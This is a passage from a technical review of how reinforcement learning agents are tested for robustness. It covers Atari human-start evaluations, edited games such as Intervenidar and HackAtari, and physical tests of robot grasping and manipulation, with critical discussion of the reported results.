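After the start, play is still deterministic apart from the agent's own random actions. An agent trained on the 100 positions could learn a sequence of actions for each, but DQN had not trained on them and so had no such sequences to replay. However, because play is deterministic, the test provides little evidence of how DQN would handle further surprises after taking over.

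### Why Gorila did better

Gorila outscored DQN in 41 of the 49 games from human starts, compared with 31 from no-op starts. Its score from human starts was at least double DQN's in 22 games. This comparison avoids the problem with the baselines because both agents face the same positions, time limit and professional score in each game. The longer time limit could still favour the agent that survives longer.

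Nair and colleagues suggest that Gorila generalises better because its 100 parallel actors see many more states. This is plausible, since an agent with wider experience is more likely to have seen something like a position from a person's game. But Gorila also had far more computation, used a different rule for adjusting its weights, and discarded unusually large errors. Its scores average five training runs per game, whereas DQN's come from one. Varying the number of actors while holding total training fixed would test the explanation, but the paper reports no such experiment.

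Gorila's advantage was also uneven. It kept most of its score in Zaxxon (77.6 to 71.3) and Wizard of Wor (314 to 257), the two games where DQN fell furthest. But its score dropped from 36.0 to 11.0 in Alien and from 70.9 to 11.6 in Amidar. In both games the player moves around a maze and leaves a visible trail, so a person's route may produce screens that none of the 100 actors had seen, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

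### Double DQN from human starts

Every estimate of an action's value contains some error, and the maximum in DQN's learning target tends to pick an action whose error is positive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if m actions are equally good and the errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, or about 0.89 for 18 actions. The inflated value then enters the targets for earlier states.

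Double DQN separates choosing the action from valuing it. The current network Q picks the action, and the older copy of the network, Q⁻, supplies its value:

y = r + γ Q⁻(s′, argmax Q(s′, a′)),

where argmax means the action a′ with the highest value. The target is too high only if the older copy also overrates the chosen action. The two networks are not independent, so this reduces the bias without removing it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, report that overestimation persists in Double DQN for this reason, and they reduce it further by training two separate value functions.

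van Hasselt and colleagues first trained Double DQN with exactly DQN's settings. In the no-op test they averaged 100 five-minute episodes at ε = 0.05. For human starts they used 100 positions per game from an expert's play, with the same 30-minute limit as Nair and colleagues. They also tested a tuned version from human starts, which refreshed the older network less often and took fewer random actions, with ε at 0.01 by the end of training and 0.001 in the test.

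The table below gives median normalised scores across games. The last three rows come from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which introduces a network that estimates the value of a state separately from the relative advantage of each action. Its Double DQN row appears to be for the tuned version.

| Agent | Games | Median, no-op starts | Median, human starts |
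|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 49 | 93.5 | 47.5 |
| Gorila | 49 | 96 | 78 |
| Double DQN | 49 | 114.7 | 88.4 |
| Double DQN, tuned | 49 | not reported | 116.7 |
| DQN | 57 | 79.1 | 68.5 |
| Double DQN | 57 | 117.8 | 110.9 |
| Dueling network with prioritised replay | 57 | 172.1 | 115.3 |

With DQN's settings, Double DQN's median score fell by 26 points from no-op starts to human starts, while DQN's fell by 46. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that Double DQN appeared more robust and that its policies did not exploit the games' determinism. The smaller drop is better evidence of robustness than Double DQN's lead from human starts, because some of that lead reflects better play overall. Double DQN also led by 21 points from no-op starts.

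The tuned version's score of 116.7 is harder to interpret. Besides having better settings, this version took far fewer random actions than DQN during testing, which made the test easier. Without a no-op score for the same 49 games, we can't tell how much it lost by starting from human positions.

Better value estimates could themselves make a policy more robust. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to known values in a small example and found larger errors where the sampled states were further apart. If the same holds in Atari games, DQN's estimates should be least reliable in states it seldom visits, and reducing overestimation should help most there. However, the researchers measured values during the agents' own play, not at the human starts.

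Individual games give a mixed picture:

| Game | Double DQN, no-op | Double DQN, human | Double DQN tuned, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 40.3 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Amidar | 41.7 | 11.5 | 10.3 |
| Zaxxon | 111.0 | 92.9 | 101.9 |
| Wizard of Wor | 110.7 | −17.3 | 143.8 |

Zaxxon fits the idea that better value estimates make agents more robust, but Wizard of Wor counts against it. DQN's overestimation was extreme in Wizard of Wor. Double DQN corrected much of it and raised the no-op score from 67.5 to 110.7, but still did worse than random play from human starts. The tuned version of Double DQN did well from human starts in that game, but several settings changed at once, so we don't know which one mattered. In Alien and Amidar, neither version did much better than DQN from human starts.

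In the 57-game results, DQN's drop is only 11 points. The eight extra games cannot explain the difference from the 49-game results. Even if DQN had scored above its old median in all eight, the median from human starts would have risen from 47.5 to at most 67.8, just below the reported 68.5. Some of the underlying DQN scores must therefore differ, perhaps because of new training runs or different test settings. This makes the typical loss from human starts less certain than it appears from the 49-game figures, although the collapses in particular games are too large to dismiss.

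The choice of test can greatly affect how agents compare. The dueling network with prioritised replay had a median score 54 points above Double DQN's from no-op starts but only 4 points above it from human starts. Its mean stayed far ahead in both tests because a few games with very high scores dominate the mean.

### A comparison that would isolate robustness

A cleaner experiment would test one trained network, keep ε and the playing time after takeover fixed, and change only who played the opening. The experimenter could save a position after the agent had played for two minutes and pair it with a position two minutes into a person's game, at the same level and with the same number of lives. The agent would then restart from each position. Positions from other agents' games would also work.

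The paired positions might still differ in difficulty, so the experiment also needs an estimate of what a good player could earn from each. A second agent, trained from positions like these until it stops improving, could provide that estimate. Suppose the first agent earns 3,000 points from its own positions and 600 from the person's, while the second earns 3,200 and 2,900. The first agent then achieves 94% of the reference score in familiar positions but only 21% in unfamiliar ones, so it is clearly not robust. If the second agent earned only 650 from the person's positions, the first agent's low score would mean that few points were available from them.

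*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) comes close to providing such a reference agent. It describes training agents from saved human positions and testing them from 100 others, so that the agents could not have learned the test positions. An agent trained this way is already familiar with human play, so its own score is weaker evidence of robustness. Adding sticky actions after takeover would address the remaining determinism.

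### What replaced human starts

Human starts were briefly a leading test. Schaul and colleagues used them as their main measure of prioritised replay because an agent could not succeed by repeating one memorised trajectory. Machado and colleagues agreed that human starts let researchers examine an agent in very different situations, but objected that it is hard for researchers to choose meaningful positions without introducing their own bias, and recommended sticky actions instead.

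Current papers generally use no-op starts, sticky actions or both, and human starts no longer appear to be in routine use. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), most implementations still default to a maximum of 30 no-ops. The policy-learning paper *ANO* (2026) uses that setting, and *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combines it with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses no-op starts in some of its tests to avoid repeated trajectories.

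*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports a re-evaluation of Rainbow under the newer procedure recommended by Machado and colleagues, whose conditions include sticky actions, the full set of joystick actions and no signal when the agent loses a life. On a scale where 100% is the human world record, Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. Several conditions changed together, so the fall does not measure robustness to any one of them.

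No-ops and sticky actions don't put an agent in the middle of a game that someone else has played. Researchers who want to test agents further from their training conditions now tend to alter the game itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) alters 17 Atari games and keeps up to 30 no-ops, sticky actions with probability 0.25 and ε = 0.001 as its ordinary test conditions.

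## Changing the contents of an Atari game

When an agent takes over from a person's game, the player, the enemies and the cleared parts of the board all differ from what it would normally see. If it plays badly, we can't tell which difference caused it. An experimenter can avoid this by editing the game's internal state, for example by removing one enemy, marking one line as already filled, or moving the player, and then letting play continue under the usual rules. This puts the agent in an unreachable state, which it cannot have met in training.

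### An editable copy of Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid and earns points the first time it crosses each line segment. Five enemies patrol the same grid, and touching one ends the episode. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of the game, Intervenidar, in which they could fill any of the 88 segments, add new ones, and place the player and enemies anywhere. The enemies' positions at each moment follow a fixed timetable.

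The agent was a Double DQN with a dueling network and prioritised replay, a strong combination at the time. It received a reward of 1 whenever the score rose. Its training scores levelled off after about 50 million actions.

In the paper's opening example, the researchers filled in one segment before play began. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it earned from the normal start.

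This failure is more surprising because the enemies move on a fixed timetable. If the agent had made its usual moves, the enemies would have been in their usual places and it would have lost little more than the points for one segment. An agent like the Brute, which replays a memorised sequence of actions, would have passed this test. The DQN agent failed because it chose its actions based on the screen, and it chose badly when the screen was slightly unfamiliar.

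### Three ways to reach off-policy states

Before editing the game, Witty and colleagues tested the agents in states that another policy could have reached. The agents took over at nine points, from 100 to 900 steps into a game, and the researchers used three ways of reaching those points.

For human starts, four people played 30 games each. The researchers picked 75 of the recorded action sequences that lasted more than 1,000 steps and took a position from each sequence at all nine points.

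In an agent swap, the agent takes over partway through a game that a different trained agent has been playing. Witty and colleagues took these positions from five of their agents, and when they tested one of the five, they used positions from only the other four. Unlike human starts, swaps don't need a person to play. However, the five agents had learned the same game by much the same method, so their positions may be more familiar to the tested agent than a person's. The researchers only assumed that the policies differed enough, and they advise others to check this.

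In the third test, the agent played normally up to the takeover point, took 10 or 20 random actions in a row, and then resumed normal play. This disturbance is much larger than the one in ε-greedy evaluation at ε = 0.05, where even three random draws in a row are uncommon.

### Five edits and their benchmarks

The researchers made five kinds of edit, all before play began. For each kind, they also trained a benchmark agent on games with that edit. The last column gives the benchmark agent's average reward as a percentage of the baseline reward.

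| Edit | Size of the change | Benchmark agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line segment | One vertical segment in a random place | 94% |
| Move the player's start | A random free tile, with at least one tile between the player and any enemy | 90% |
| Fill line segments | One to four segments that don't touch | 77% |
| Shift an enemy | One enemy, 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove enemies | One to four of the five | 14% |

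A benchmark agent's score in an edited game is a lower bound on the reward still available after the edit. For four of the edits, the benchmark agent earned between 74% and 94% of the baseline, so added difficulty cannot explain a collapse in the original agent's score on those edits.

The figure of 14% for removed enemies is strange, because fewer enemies should make the game easier. The enemies follow a fixed schedule, so any route that is safe with five of them is also safe with one, and the best possible reward from filling lines cannot have fallen. Players of Amidar can also catch enemies for points during brief periods, and removing enemies leaves fewer to catch, but this effect seems too small to explain such a large drop. More likely, the benchmark agent learned badly, perhaps because the number of enemies kept changing. The paper gives no explanation. Whatever the cause, this benchmark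 doesn't show how much a competent player could have earned.

### Two measures of failure

Witty and colleagues used two measures. The first is the total reward the agent collects from a given state onwards. The second is the error of its value estimate,

VEE(s) = v̂(s) − v(s),

where v̂(s) is the value the network assigns to state s and v(s) is the return the agent actually gets by following its policy from there. If the network predicts a return of 5 and the agent earns 1, the error is 4.

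The second measure is informative even in a hopeless position, where the error is small if the network estimates a value near zero. A large positive error means that the estimated value was much higher than the reward the agent went on to earn.

### What the Amidar agents did

Filled segments and moved starts hurt the agent's performance most. From these positions the agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without crossing any segments. In the trials the researchers plotted step by step, episodes were shorter and value errors were larger after edits than after human starts, agent swaps or random actions.

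In the unedited game, the value errors were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated their value. Double DQN's learning rule reduces overestimation during training but did not prevent it in these unfamiliar states.

The errors were largest where rewards were lowest, and Witty and colleagues took this as a sign that choosing good actions depends on estimating values correctly. Part of this relationship follows from the formula for the error, which subtracts the actual return, so if the estimate stays the same and the return falls, the error must grow. Their chart also divides each error by the reward in the same condition, which exaggerates the pattern. The safer conclusion is that the network kept predicting high returns when the agent was about to do badly.

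The researchers also compared the activity of the network's last layer in edited positions with its activity in training positions. The distance was greatest when segments had been filled in or the starting position had been moved. The network therefore represented these positions as unlike any in its training, and the agent had no useful response to them.

### Changes to training

Witty and colleagues then varied the training to try to get a more general policy. The most effective change was to begin every training episode with 50 random actions. This almost doubled the agent's reward both from human starts and after all five edits. The resulting agent beat the baseline agent in every condition and, with a shifted enemy, came close to the benchmark agent that had trained on shifted enemies.

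Practice at recovering from random actions could explain a gain in the tests with 10 or 20 random actions. It explains a gain in the edited games less fully, because the agent still could not have seen those games in training.

Stopping training before scores levelled off slightly improved performance in unfamiliar states but lowered the agent's score in the normal game. Some smaller networks also did better, especially one with half as many units in its fully connected layers. Both results resemble overfitting elsewhere in machine learning, where a large model trained for a long time fits its training data too closely. They are weaker evidence than the gain from random openings, because the effects were smaller and the paper reports no repeated training runs to show how much agents vary by chance.

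In a separate experiment, the researchers froze each network's convolutional layers, which process the image. They then retrained the rest of the network for 25 million steps on a version of Amidar in which the enemies moved by a different rule. The agents that had coped best with unfamiliar positions were not consistently better at learning the new version. Random openings may therefore have improved how the agents chose actions more than how their networks represented the screen.

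All of this comes from one game and one family of agents, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

### Altered Breakout and Schema Networks

Witty and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that an agent with a suitable representation of the game can cope with edits like theirs. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested this on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks.

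A Schema Network learns rules that predict what happens next and uses them to plan its actions. It receives a list of entities, such as bricks, balls and parts of the paddle, with their positions and types. Each rule, or schema, predicts an event at the next step if all of its conditions hold now. For example, a schema might predict that a ball touching the paddle will move upwards. Several schemas can predict the same event, and any one of them is enough. The learning procedure adds schemas one at a time, accepting only those that make no false predictions on the training data and explain something the existing ones don't.

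To play, the system looks for the earliest reward that seems achievable and works backwards to find actions that lead to it. If someone puts a wall in the middle of the screen, the old schemas still hold and only the plan has to change.

Kansky and colleagues compared it with A3C, which learns a policy directly. They trained neither system on the altered games. The table shows average points per episode.

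| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Small group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network's score barely dropped when the paddle or the wall changed. In the juggling game, it came close to the perfect score of zero, which means dropping no balls.

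A3C scored far lower, but without its score on standard Breakout we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the changes. It had trained for only 200,000 frames, compared with 10 million for the original DQN, so it may not have played the standard game well either. The Schema Network had even less training, 100,000 frames on a smaller version of Breakout. Learning that fast is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the changes lowered A3C's score.

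A more basic objection is that the Schema Network did not have to interpret images. Kansky and colleagues anticipated this and gave a second version of A3C an extra 34 input channels marking the shapes on the screen and the parts of the paddle. These helped with the raised paddle and with juggling but made little difference in the other two games, so better input alone does not explain the Schema Network's lead. The inputs still differed, because A3C had to extract objects from a grid of channels, while the Schema Network started with a list of them and a built-in assumption that nearby objects affect one another. The Schema Network also relied on error-free input and a deterministic game.

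The experiment therefore shows that a system can handle new layouts once it has the objects and the right rules. It does not show whether a network can learn this from pixels, and Witty and colleagues noted in 2018 that nobody had yet shown a deep reinforcement learning agent doing so.

### HackAtari and simplified games

Rebuilding a game takes a lot of work, which is one reason these early studies covered one game each. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool that edits the memory of the original Atari games while they run. By 2025 the tool offered more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

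Some of these variations change the contents of the state, as Witty and colleagues did. Others repeatedly overwrite the same memory cell, which in effect changes a rule. In one version of Pong, for example, the tool holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. Still others only recolour objects, which changes what the agent sees but not the gameplay.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports tests of six deep learning algorithms on 32 variations of 17 games. Most of the variations should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The agents trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. The table gives scores before and after the change for DQN, PPO, which improves a policy directly in small steps, and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of the game running in parallel. Each score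 is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Pong, opponent still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
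| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders, shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The researchers chose one variation in each of 15 games for a closer comparison. DQN's raw score fell by more than 85% in 12 of them. IMPALA was the most robust of the six, but its lead over an agent that acts at random still shrank by more than half in 10 of the 15 games.

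Not every change causes a large loss, though. Recolouring the bricks in Breakout did little harm, and DQN and IMPALA scored several times more in Star Gunner once the flying enemies stopped moving. It is hard to predict from a description of a change which agents will score lower.

The Pong agent may miss the ball because it relies on the opponent's paddle to locate it. In the normal game, that paddle follows the ball up and down, and earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents learn to use this cue. When the opponent stops following the ball, the cue would mislead the agent. An image of which parts of the screen influence the network would not reveal the problem, because it highlights the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sound policy.

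The researchers also tested agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels. Most of these were largely unaffected by changes of colour, and one type, which uses decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance in 9 of the 15 games. But all of them performed much worse in many games where the gameplay had changed. This supports reading the Schema Networks result cautiously, since object-level input helps but does not by itself produce a policy that adapts.

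### The comparison with people

The researchers recruited about 130 people online (the paper gives both 128 and 134) to play the same 15 variations. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes as a test and its variation for another 15. Scores rose in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. In Ms. Pac-Man, people's scores still fell less than those of any deep agent.

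Like Witty and colleagues' benchmark agents, these players show that the points were attainable. However, the comparison somewhat overstates how much more adaptable people are than the agents. Everyone played the variation last, after about half an hour with the game, so some of the improvement probably came from practice. People could also keep learning during the final 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were fixed. A beginner with a low score also has more room to improve than an agent that already plays at an expert level. But these differences don't come close to explaining why DQN, which had been winning at Pong by about 19 points, lost by about 15 once its opponent became easier to beat.

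### How much to expect of an agent trained on one game

One could object that an agent trained on one game should not be expected to do well at another, because it is trained only to maximise the score in the game it is given. If the opponent's paddle always follows the ball during training, using the paddle as a guide is a good strategy, and the agent could not have learned from its experience that the ball was the right thing to watch.

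The objection is strong for some variations. In Kangaroo, players can earn points by punching monkeys, and the researchers describe agents that do this instead of rescuing the baby kangaroo, which is the aim of the game. Removing the monkeys takes away the reward these agents had learned to collect. A score of zero then shows that the agent had learned a different goal from the one the designers intended, but the original scoring had encouraged that goal.

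The objection that the altered game is a different game is much weaker for the filled segment in Amidar. The rules were unchanged, and the agent's usual route would still have worked. The agent had also seen plenty of filled segments, because it filled them itself in every episode, but it had never seen one at the start. If this counts as a different game, hardly any change would be small enough to test generalization.

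The usual reply to the objection is that people handle such changes easily. That is good evidence that the changes are reasonable, but people come to Atari with years of experience of objects, obstacles and other games, so they know that a red boxer is still a boxer. An agent that has only ever seen one game has had no chance to learn which features can vary without mattering, so its failure does not prove that the learning algorithm worked badly. The failure still undermines the inference from a human-level score to a human-like grasp of the game, and anyone who wants to use a policy in changing conditions has to deal with it whatever its cause.

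Newer tools make it easier to separate these cases. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that experimenters can edit the rules directly. Experimenters can, for example, move the ladders in Kangaroo, which HackAtari cannot do because the ladders' positions are not stored in the memory it edits. In 15 of the rebuilt games, PPO agents again performed worse under most changes, including simplifications. The tests used no random or sticky actions, so some of the low scores may come from agents stuck in loops. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some modifications are not meaningful tests because they change the objective or the best policy, and they recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately.

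## Physical tests of robot grasping and manipulation

Researchers can delete one enemy from an Atari game and leave everything else exactly as it was. They can't edit a real room this precisely, but they can move things in it by hand. Before a trial, they can move the object that a robot arm has to pick up or the target where it has to place something, or they can add clutter. These changes alter the true state, whereas moving the camera or changing the lighting alters only what the policy observes. Worn fingers and imprecise motors change the arm's dynamics, because the same command then produces a different movement. Researchers can also push the object away while the arm is reaching for it.

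Physical trials never repeat exactly, so a robot that replays a fixed sequence of movements soon fails, even without sticky actions. But physical trials are slow, and researchers usually run far fewer of them than Atari episodes. Some of the most striking evidence is only on video, which shows that a robot recovered at least once but not how often it failed.

### A single look before the grasp

Pinto and Gupta (2015), in *Supersizing Self-supervision*, built a grasping system that takes one image and then carries out the grasp without further visual feedback. Their Baxter robot made about 50,000 attempts to pick up objects from a table over 700 hours, and a force sensor in the gripper detected whether each attempt succeeded.

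They used these attempts to train a convolutional network on small patches of the camera image. For each patch, the network gives 18 scores that estimate whether a grasp at the centre would succeed at each gripper angle from 0° to 170° in steps of 10°. The system scores many patches, picks the best place and angle, and sends the arm there without checking the image again. The robot lifted objects it had never seen in 66% of attempts, and objects it had trained on in 73%.

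The system can't correct a miss, so Pinto and Gupta looked for grasps that could tolerate small errors in position. They took the ten highest-scoring grasps, scored ten neighbouring patches around each, and chose the grasp with the best neighbourhood average. A grasp that would work anywhere in a small area can tolerate an error of a few millimetres, but the arm will miss if the object rolls several centimetres after the camera has taken its picture.

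### Choosing the motion again at each step

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) built a system that keeps processing camera images while the arm moves. Over two months, between 6 and 14 arms at a time made more than 800,000 attempts to pick household and office objects out of bins. Each arm had a two-finger gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera. The camera angle varied slightly from arm to arm, and the grippers wore down unevenly.

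The arms started with random motions, which picked something up 10% to 30% of the time. About half the data came from these motions and the rest from the latest version of the network. To label each attempt, the system checked whether the fingers had closed fully and compared images of the bin before and after the gripper dropped whatever it held.

The network estimates the probability that the gripper will pick something up if it moves by a vector v and then closes. The vector specifies a three-dimensional shift and a rotation about the vertical axis. The network takes v, the current image, and an image taken before the arm came into view as inputs.

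An attempt with T steps gives T training examples. The example for step t consists of the image at that step, the vector p_T − p_t from the gripper's pose at that step to the pose where it closed, and the outcome of the grasp. If the gripper closed 12 cm to the left of its position at step 3 and grasped nothing, the network learns to predict failure for a move 12 cm to the left given the image at step 3.

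When the robot is grasping, a controller repeats the following loop two to five times a second:

1. It takes a new image and samples 64 candidate motions.
2. It scores them with the network, fits a normal distribution to the best six, and samples 64 more from that distribution. It does three rounds of this in total and keeps the best motion.
3. It divides the predicted success of closing the gripper now by the predicted success of the best motion. Above 0.9, it closes the gripper. At 0.5 or below, it raises the gripper and moves. In between, it just moves.

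For example, if closing now scores 0.45 and the best motion scores 0.75, the ratio is 0.6 and the gripper keeps moving. If the object then rolls away, closing might score 0.1 and the best motion 0.7. The ratio drops to 0.14, so the gripper lifts and moves toward the object's new position. The controller can respond to disturbances without a special rule because it chooses a new motion from each new image.

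### Failure rates with and without feedback

Levine and colleagues compared this system with an open-loop version that had the same network design and training data. Like Pinto and Gupta's system, the open-loop version chose one grasp from an initial image. It then used a measured camera calibration to reach that point. The comparison also included random grasps and a hand-designed system with a depth camera. All the test objects were new to the robots. The table gives the percentage of grasps that failed.

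| Method | Objects put back, 100 grasps | Objects removed, first 10 grasps | Objects removed, first 30 grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69 | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| Hand-designed | 35 | 32.5 | 50.8 |
| Open loop | 43 | 27.5 | 33.7 |
| Continuous servoing | 20 | 10.0 | 17.5 |

The last two columns average four runs. Continuous servoing, in which the controller keeps correcting the gripper's motion, roughly halved the open-loop failure rate. This is good evidence that feedback helped, but these trials don't measure recovery from a deliberate disturbance. Objects moved when the gripper bumped into them, and the arm didn't always go exactly where the controller sent it. Either problem, or errors in its camera calibration, could have made the open-loop version fail, and the failure rates don't separate these causes.

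Levine and colleagues report that the robot repositions its gripper when objects move, but they give no success rate for objects that someone moved on purpose. They refer readers to a video for these corrections. The system worked without being told where its camera was, after training on images from many slightly different camera angles, but they report no test with the camera in a position missing from the training data. They also expected the system to do badly on shelves or in narrow spaces, because every training grasp had taken place on a flat surface.

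### Supervised prediction or reinforcement learning

The network takes an image and a motion and learns to predict whether the motion will succeed, through supervised training on recorded outcomes. DQN, by contrast, learns partly from its own value estimates.

Levine and colleagues explain that their method is close to reinforcement learning. If the robot makes only one motion before closing the gripper, and the reward is 1 for a successful grasp and 0 otherwise, the network's prediction is an estimate of the action-value function Q. Collecting more data with the latest network and then retraining it is a form of reinforcement learning called fitted Q iteration.

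When the gripper makes more than one motion, the correspondence depends on an assumption. The training examples treat a winding path from p_t to p_T as if the gripper had moved straight there, which is wrong if it knocked something over on the way. This approximation lets the network learn from recorded outcomes alone and avoids the instability that arises when a network learns from its own estimates. But the network cannot learn to push an object into a better position before grasping it, because its training ignores how intermediate movements change the scene.

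### Targets that are not where the controller expects

Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, measured the effect of a deliberate disturbance. Their PR2, a two-armed research robot, used reinforcement learning to learn to press one toy block onto another and to slide a tight-fitting wooden ring onto a peg, taking about ten minutes per task. Its controllers had no camera. At each moment, the controller set the motor torques as a linear function of the arm's deviation from a planned trajectory, plus a little random noise.

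The researchers then moved the lower block or the peg without updating the controller's input, so it still aimed for the old position. This disturbance changed the true state and made part of the observation false. For comparison, they tried a straight-line movement towards the expected position. Each cell in the table gives successes out of five trials.

| Task and controller | Not moved | Moved 1 cm | Moved 2 cm | Moved 3 cm |
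|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, trained with a fixed target | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Block, trained with shifts of about 2 cm | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Block, straight line | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring, trained with a fixed target | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring, trained with shifts of about 2 cm | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ring, straight line | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

At 1 cm, the learned controller placed the block in all five trials, while the straight-line movement placed it in none. Even with five trials each, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Many other differences in the table are too small to support a conclusion.

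Suppose a robot succeeds in 9 trials out of 10. One standard way of finding a 95% interval for its true success rate p is to keep every value for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p:

|0.9 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10).

The success rates that satisfy this run from about 0.60 to 0.98, so the robot might fail anywhere from about 2% to 40% of the time.

By the same method, 5 successes out of 5 give an interval of 57% to 100%, and 3 out of 5 give 23% to 88%. The intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from the block results at 2 cm whether training with shifted targets helped. To have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 90% from one of 80%, a researcher would need about 200 trials in each condition. Even this assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful when the same arm handles the same object repeatedly.

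Levine, Wagener and Abbeel also trained neural networks to handle several target positions. The network for the block succeeded in 17 of 20 trials at its four training positions and in all 25 trials at five new ones. The new positions were easier for the arm to reach because they were in the interior of the base, while the training positions were at its corners.

The network for the ring at first overfitted. The arm's pose differed so much between the four training positions that the network effectively learned to recognise which of the four it was in and ignored the peg's exact location. The researchers then made the robot's other hand, which held the peg, vary its position slightly from trial to trial, so that recognising one of four positions was no longer enough. The retrained network succeeded at all the new positions.

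### From camera images to motor torques

*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn et al., 2015) extended this approach to camera input. Its network takes a camera image and the arm's joint readings and directly sets the torques of the PR2's seven arm motors. The researchers trained it by guided policy search, which combines reinforcement learning and supervised learning. For each of several known object positions, the robot first learns a simple controller that receives all the positions as input. The network then learns to reproduce the controllers' actions from camera images and joint readings, without receiving the object positions.

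If the network only copied good trajectories, a small mistake could take the arm into a state missing from its training data, where the network might make a larger one. Guided policy search therefore alternates between adjusting the controllers that produce the trajectories, so that they visit states closer to those the network would reach, and training the network on the new data.

The researchers tested each policy on the target positions used in training, on new positions, and on the training positions with visual distractors. In training, the target's position varied by 10 to 20 cm in each direction. The table gives success rates, with the number of trials in brackets.

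| Task | Training positions | New positions | Visual distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a coat hanger on a rack | 100% (18) | 100% (24) | 100% (18) |
| Fit a block into a shape-sorting cube | 96.3% (27) | 91.7% (36) | 87.5% (40) |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 91.1% (45) | 86.7% (60) | 78.3% (60) |
| Screw a cap onto a bottle | 88.9% (27) | 83.3% (12) | 62.5% (40) |

In every task, the success rate fell little or not at all with new positions. The bottle result comes from only 12 trials, however, of which 10 succeeded, giving a 95% interval of 55% to 95%. For the hammer, the new conditions also included new ways of gripping the handle.

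Distractors did more harm in the bottle task. The policy succeeded in 24 of 27 trials without them and 25 of 40 with them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For the cube, the researchers' "visual test" also changed the physical setup, because they put the cube on a table instead of leaving it in the robot's other gripper. A cube on a table may move differently when the block presses against it, which could explain some of the drop in success.

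The figures in the table cover only milder visual changes, with distractors kept separate from the target object. When Levine and colleagues changed the backdrop drastically, or put distractors right next to the object or in front of it, the policies tended to do badly. The researchers show these failures on video but give no rates for them.

The small amount of training probably limits how robust such policies can be. The coat-hanger policy learned from 156 trials of five seconds each. Ennen, Bresenitz and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning Robust Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search via Generative Motor Reflexes* that guided policy search uses so few real trials that its networks are robust only near the trajectories the robot has explored.

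### Pushing the object away

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to train a closed-loop grasping policy on a much larger scale. Seven arms made 580,000 grasp attempts over about 800 robot hours. The reward was 1 if the arm was holding an object above a certain height at the end of the attempt and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for each step.

QT-Opt is a form of Q-learning for continuous actions. DQN can compare the values of all 18 joystick actions, but an arm can move in infinitely many ways, so QT-Opt searches for a good action by sampling, as the 2016 controller did. In each of two rounds, it samples 64 candidate actions and selects the best six. It uses this search both to move the robot and to compute learning targets. To limit overestimation, each target uses the lower of two value estimates from older copies of the network.

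The policy can also do more than the 2016 system. It decides when to open or close the gripper and when to end the attempt, and it learns how each step affects the chance of a successful grasp later. It can knock a bottle over to make it easier to pick up, or let go of a slipping object and grasp it again.

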